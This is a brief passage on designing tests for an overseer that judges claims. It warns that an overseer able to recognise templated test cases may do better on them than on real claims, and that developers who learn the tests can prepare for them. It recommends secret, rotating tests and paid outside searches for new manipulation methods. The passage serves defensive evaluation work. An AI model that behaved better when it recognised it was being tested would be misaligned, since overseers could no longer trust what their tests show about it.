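If the overseer can recognise test cases, perhaps because they all follow one template, it may do better on them than on real claims. If developers learn what the test cases are, they can prepare for them, as they can for a public benchmark. The operator should therefore draw test cases from real claims, keep them secret and replace them regularly. They will still mostly cover manipulation that somebody has already thought of. Dalvi and colleagues' second filter did well when the spammer's options were known exactly, but an operator can't count on knowing a real manipulator's options that well. Paying outsiders to look for new manipulation methods on a private copy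 of the system would widen the range of tests, and each method they found could become a permanent test case.
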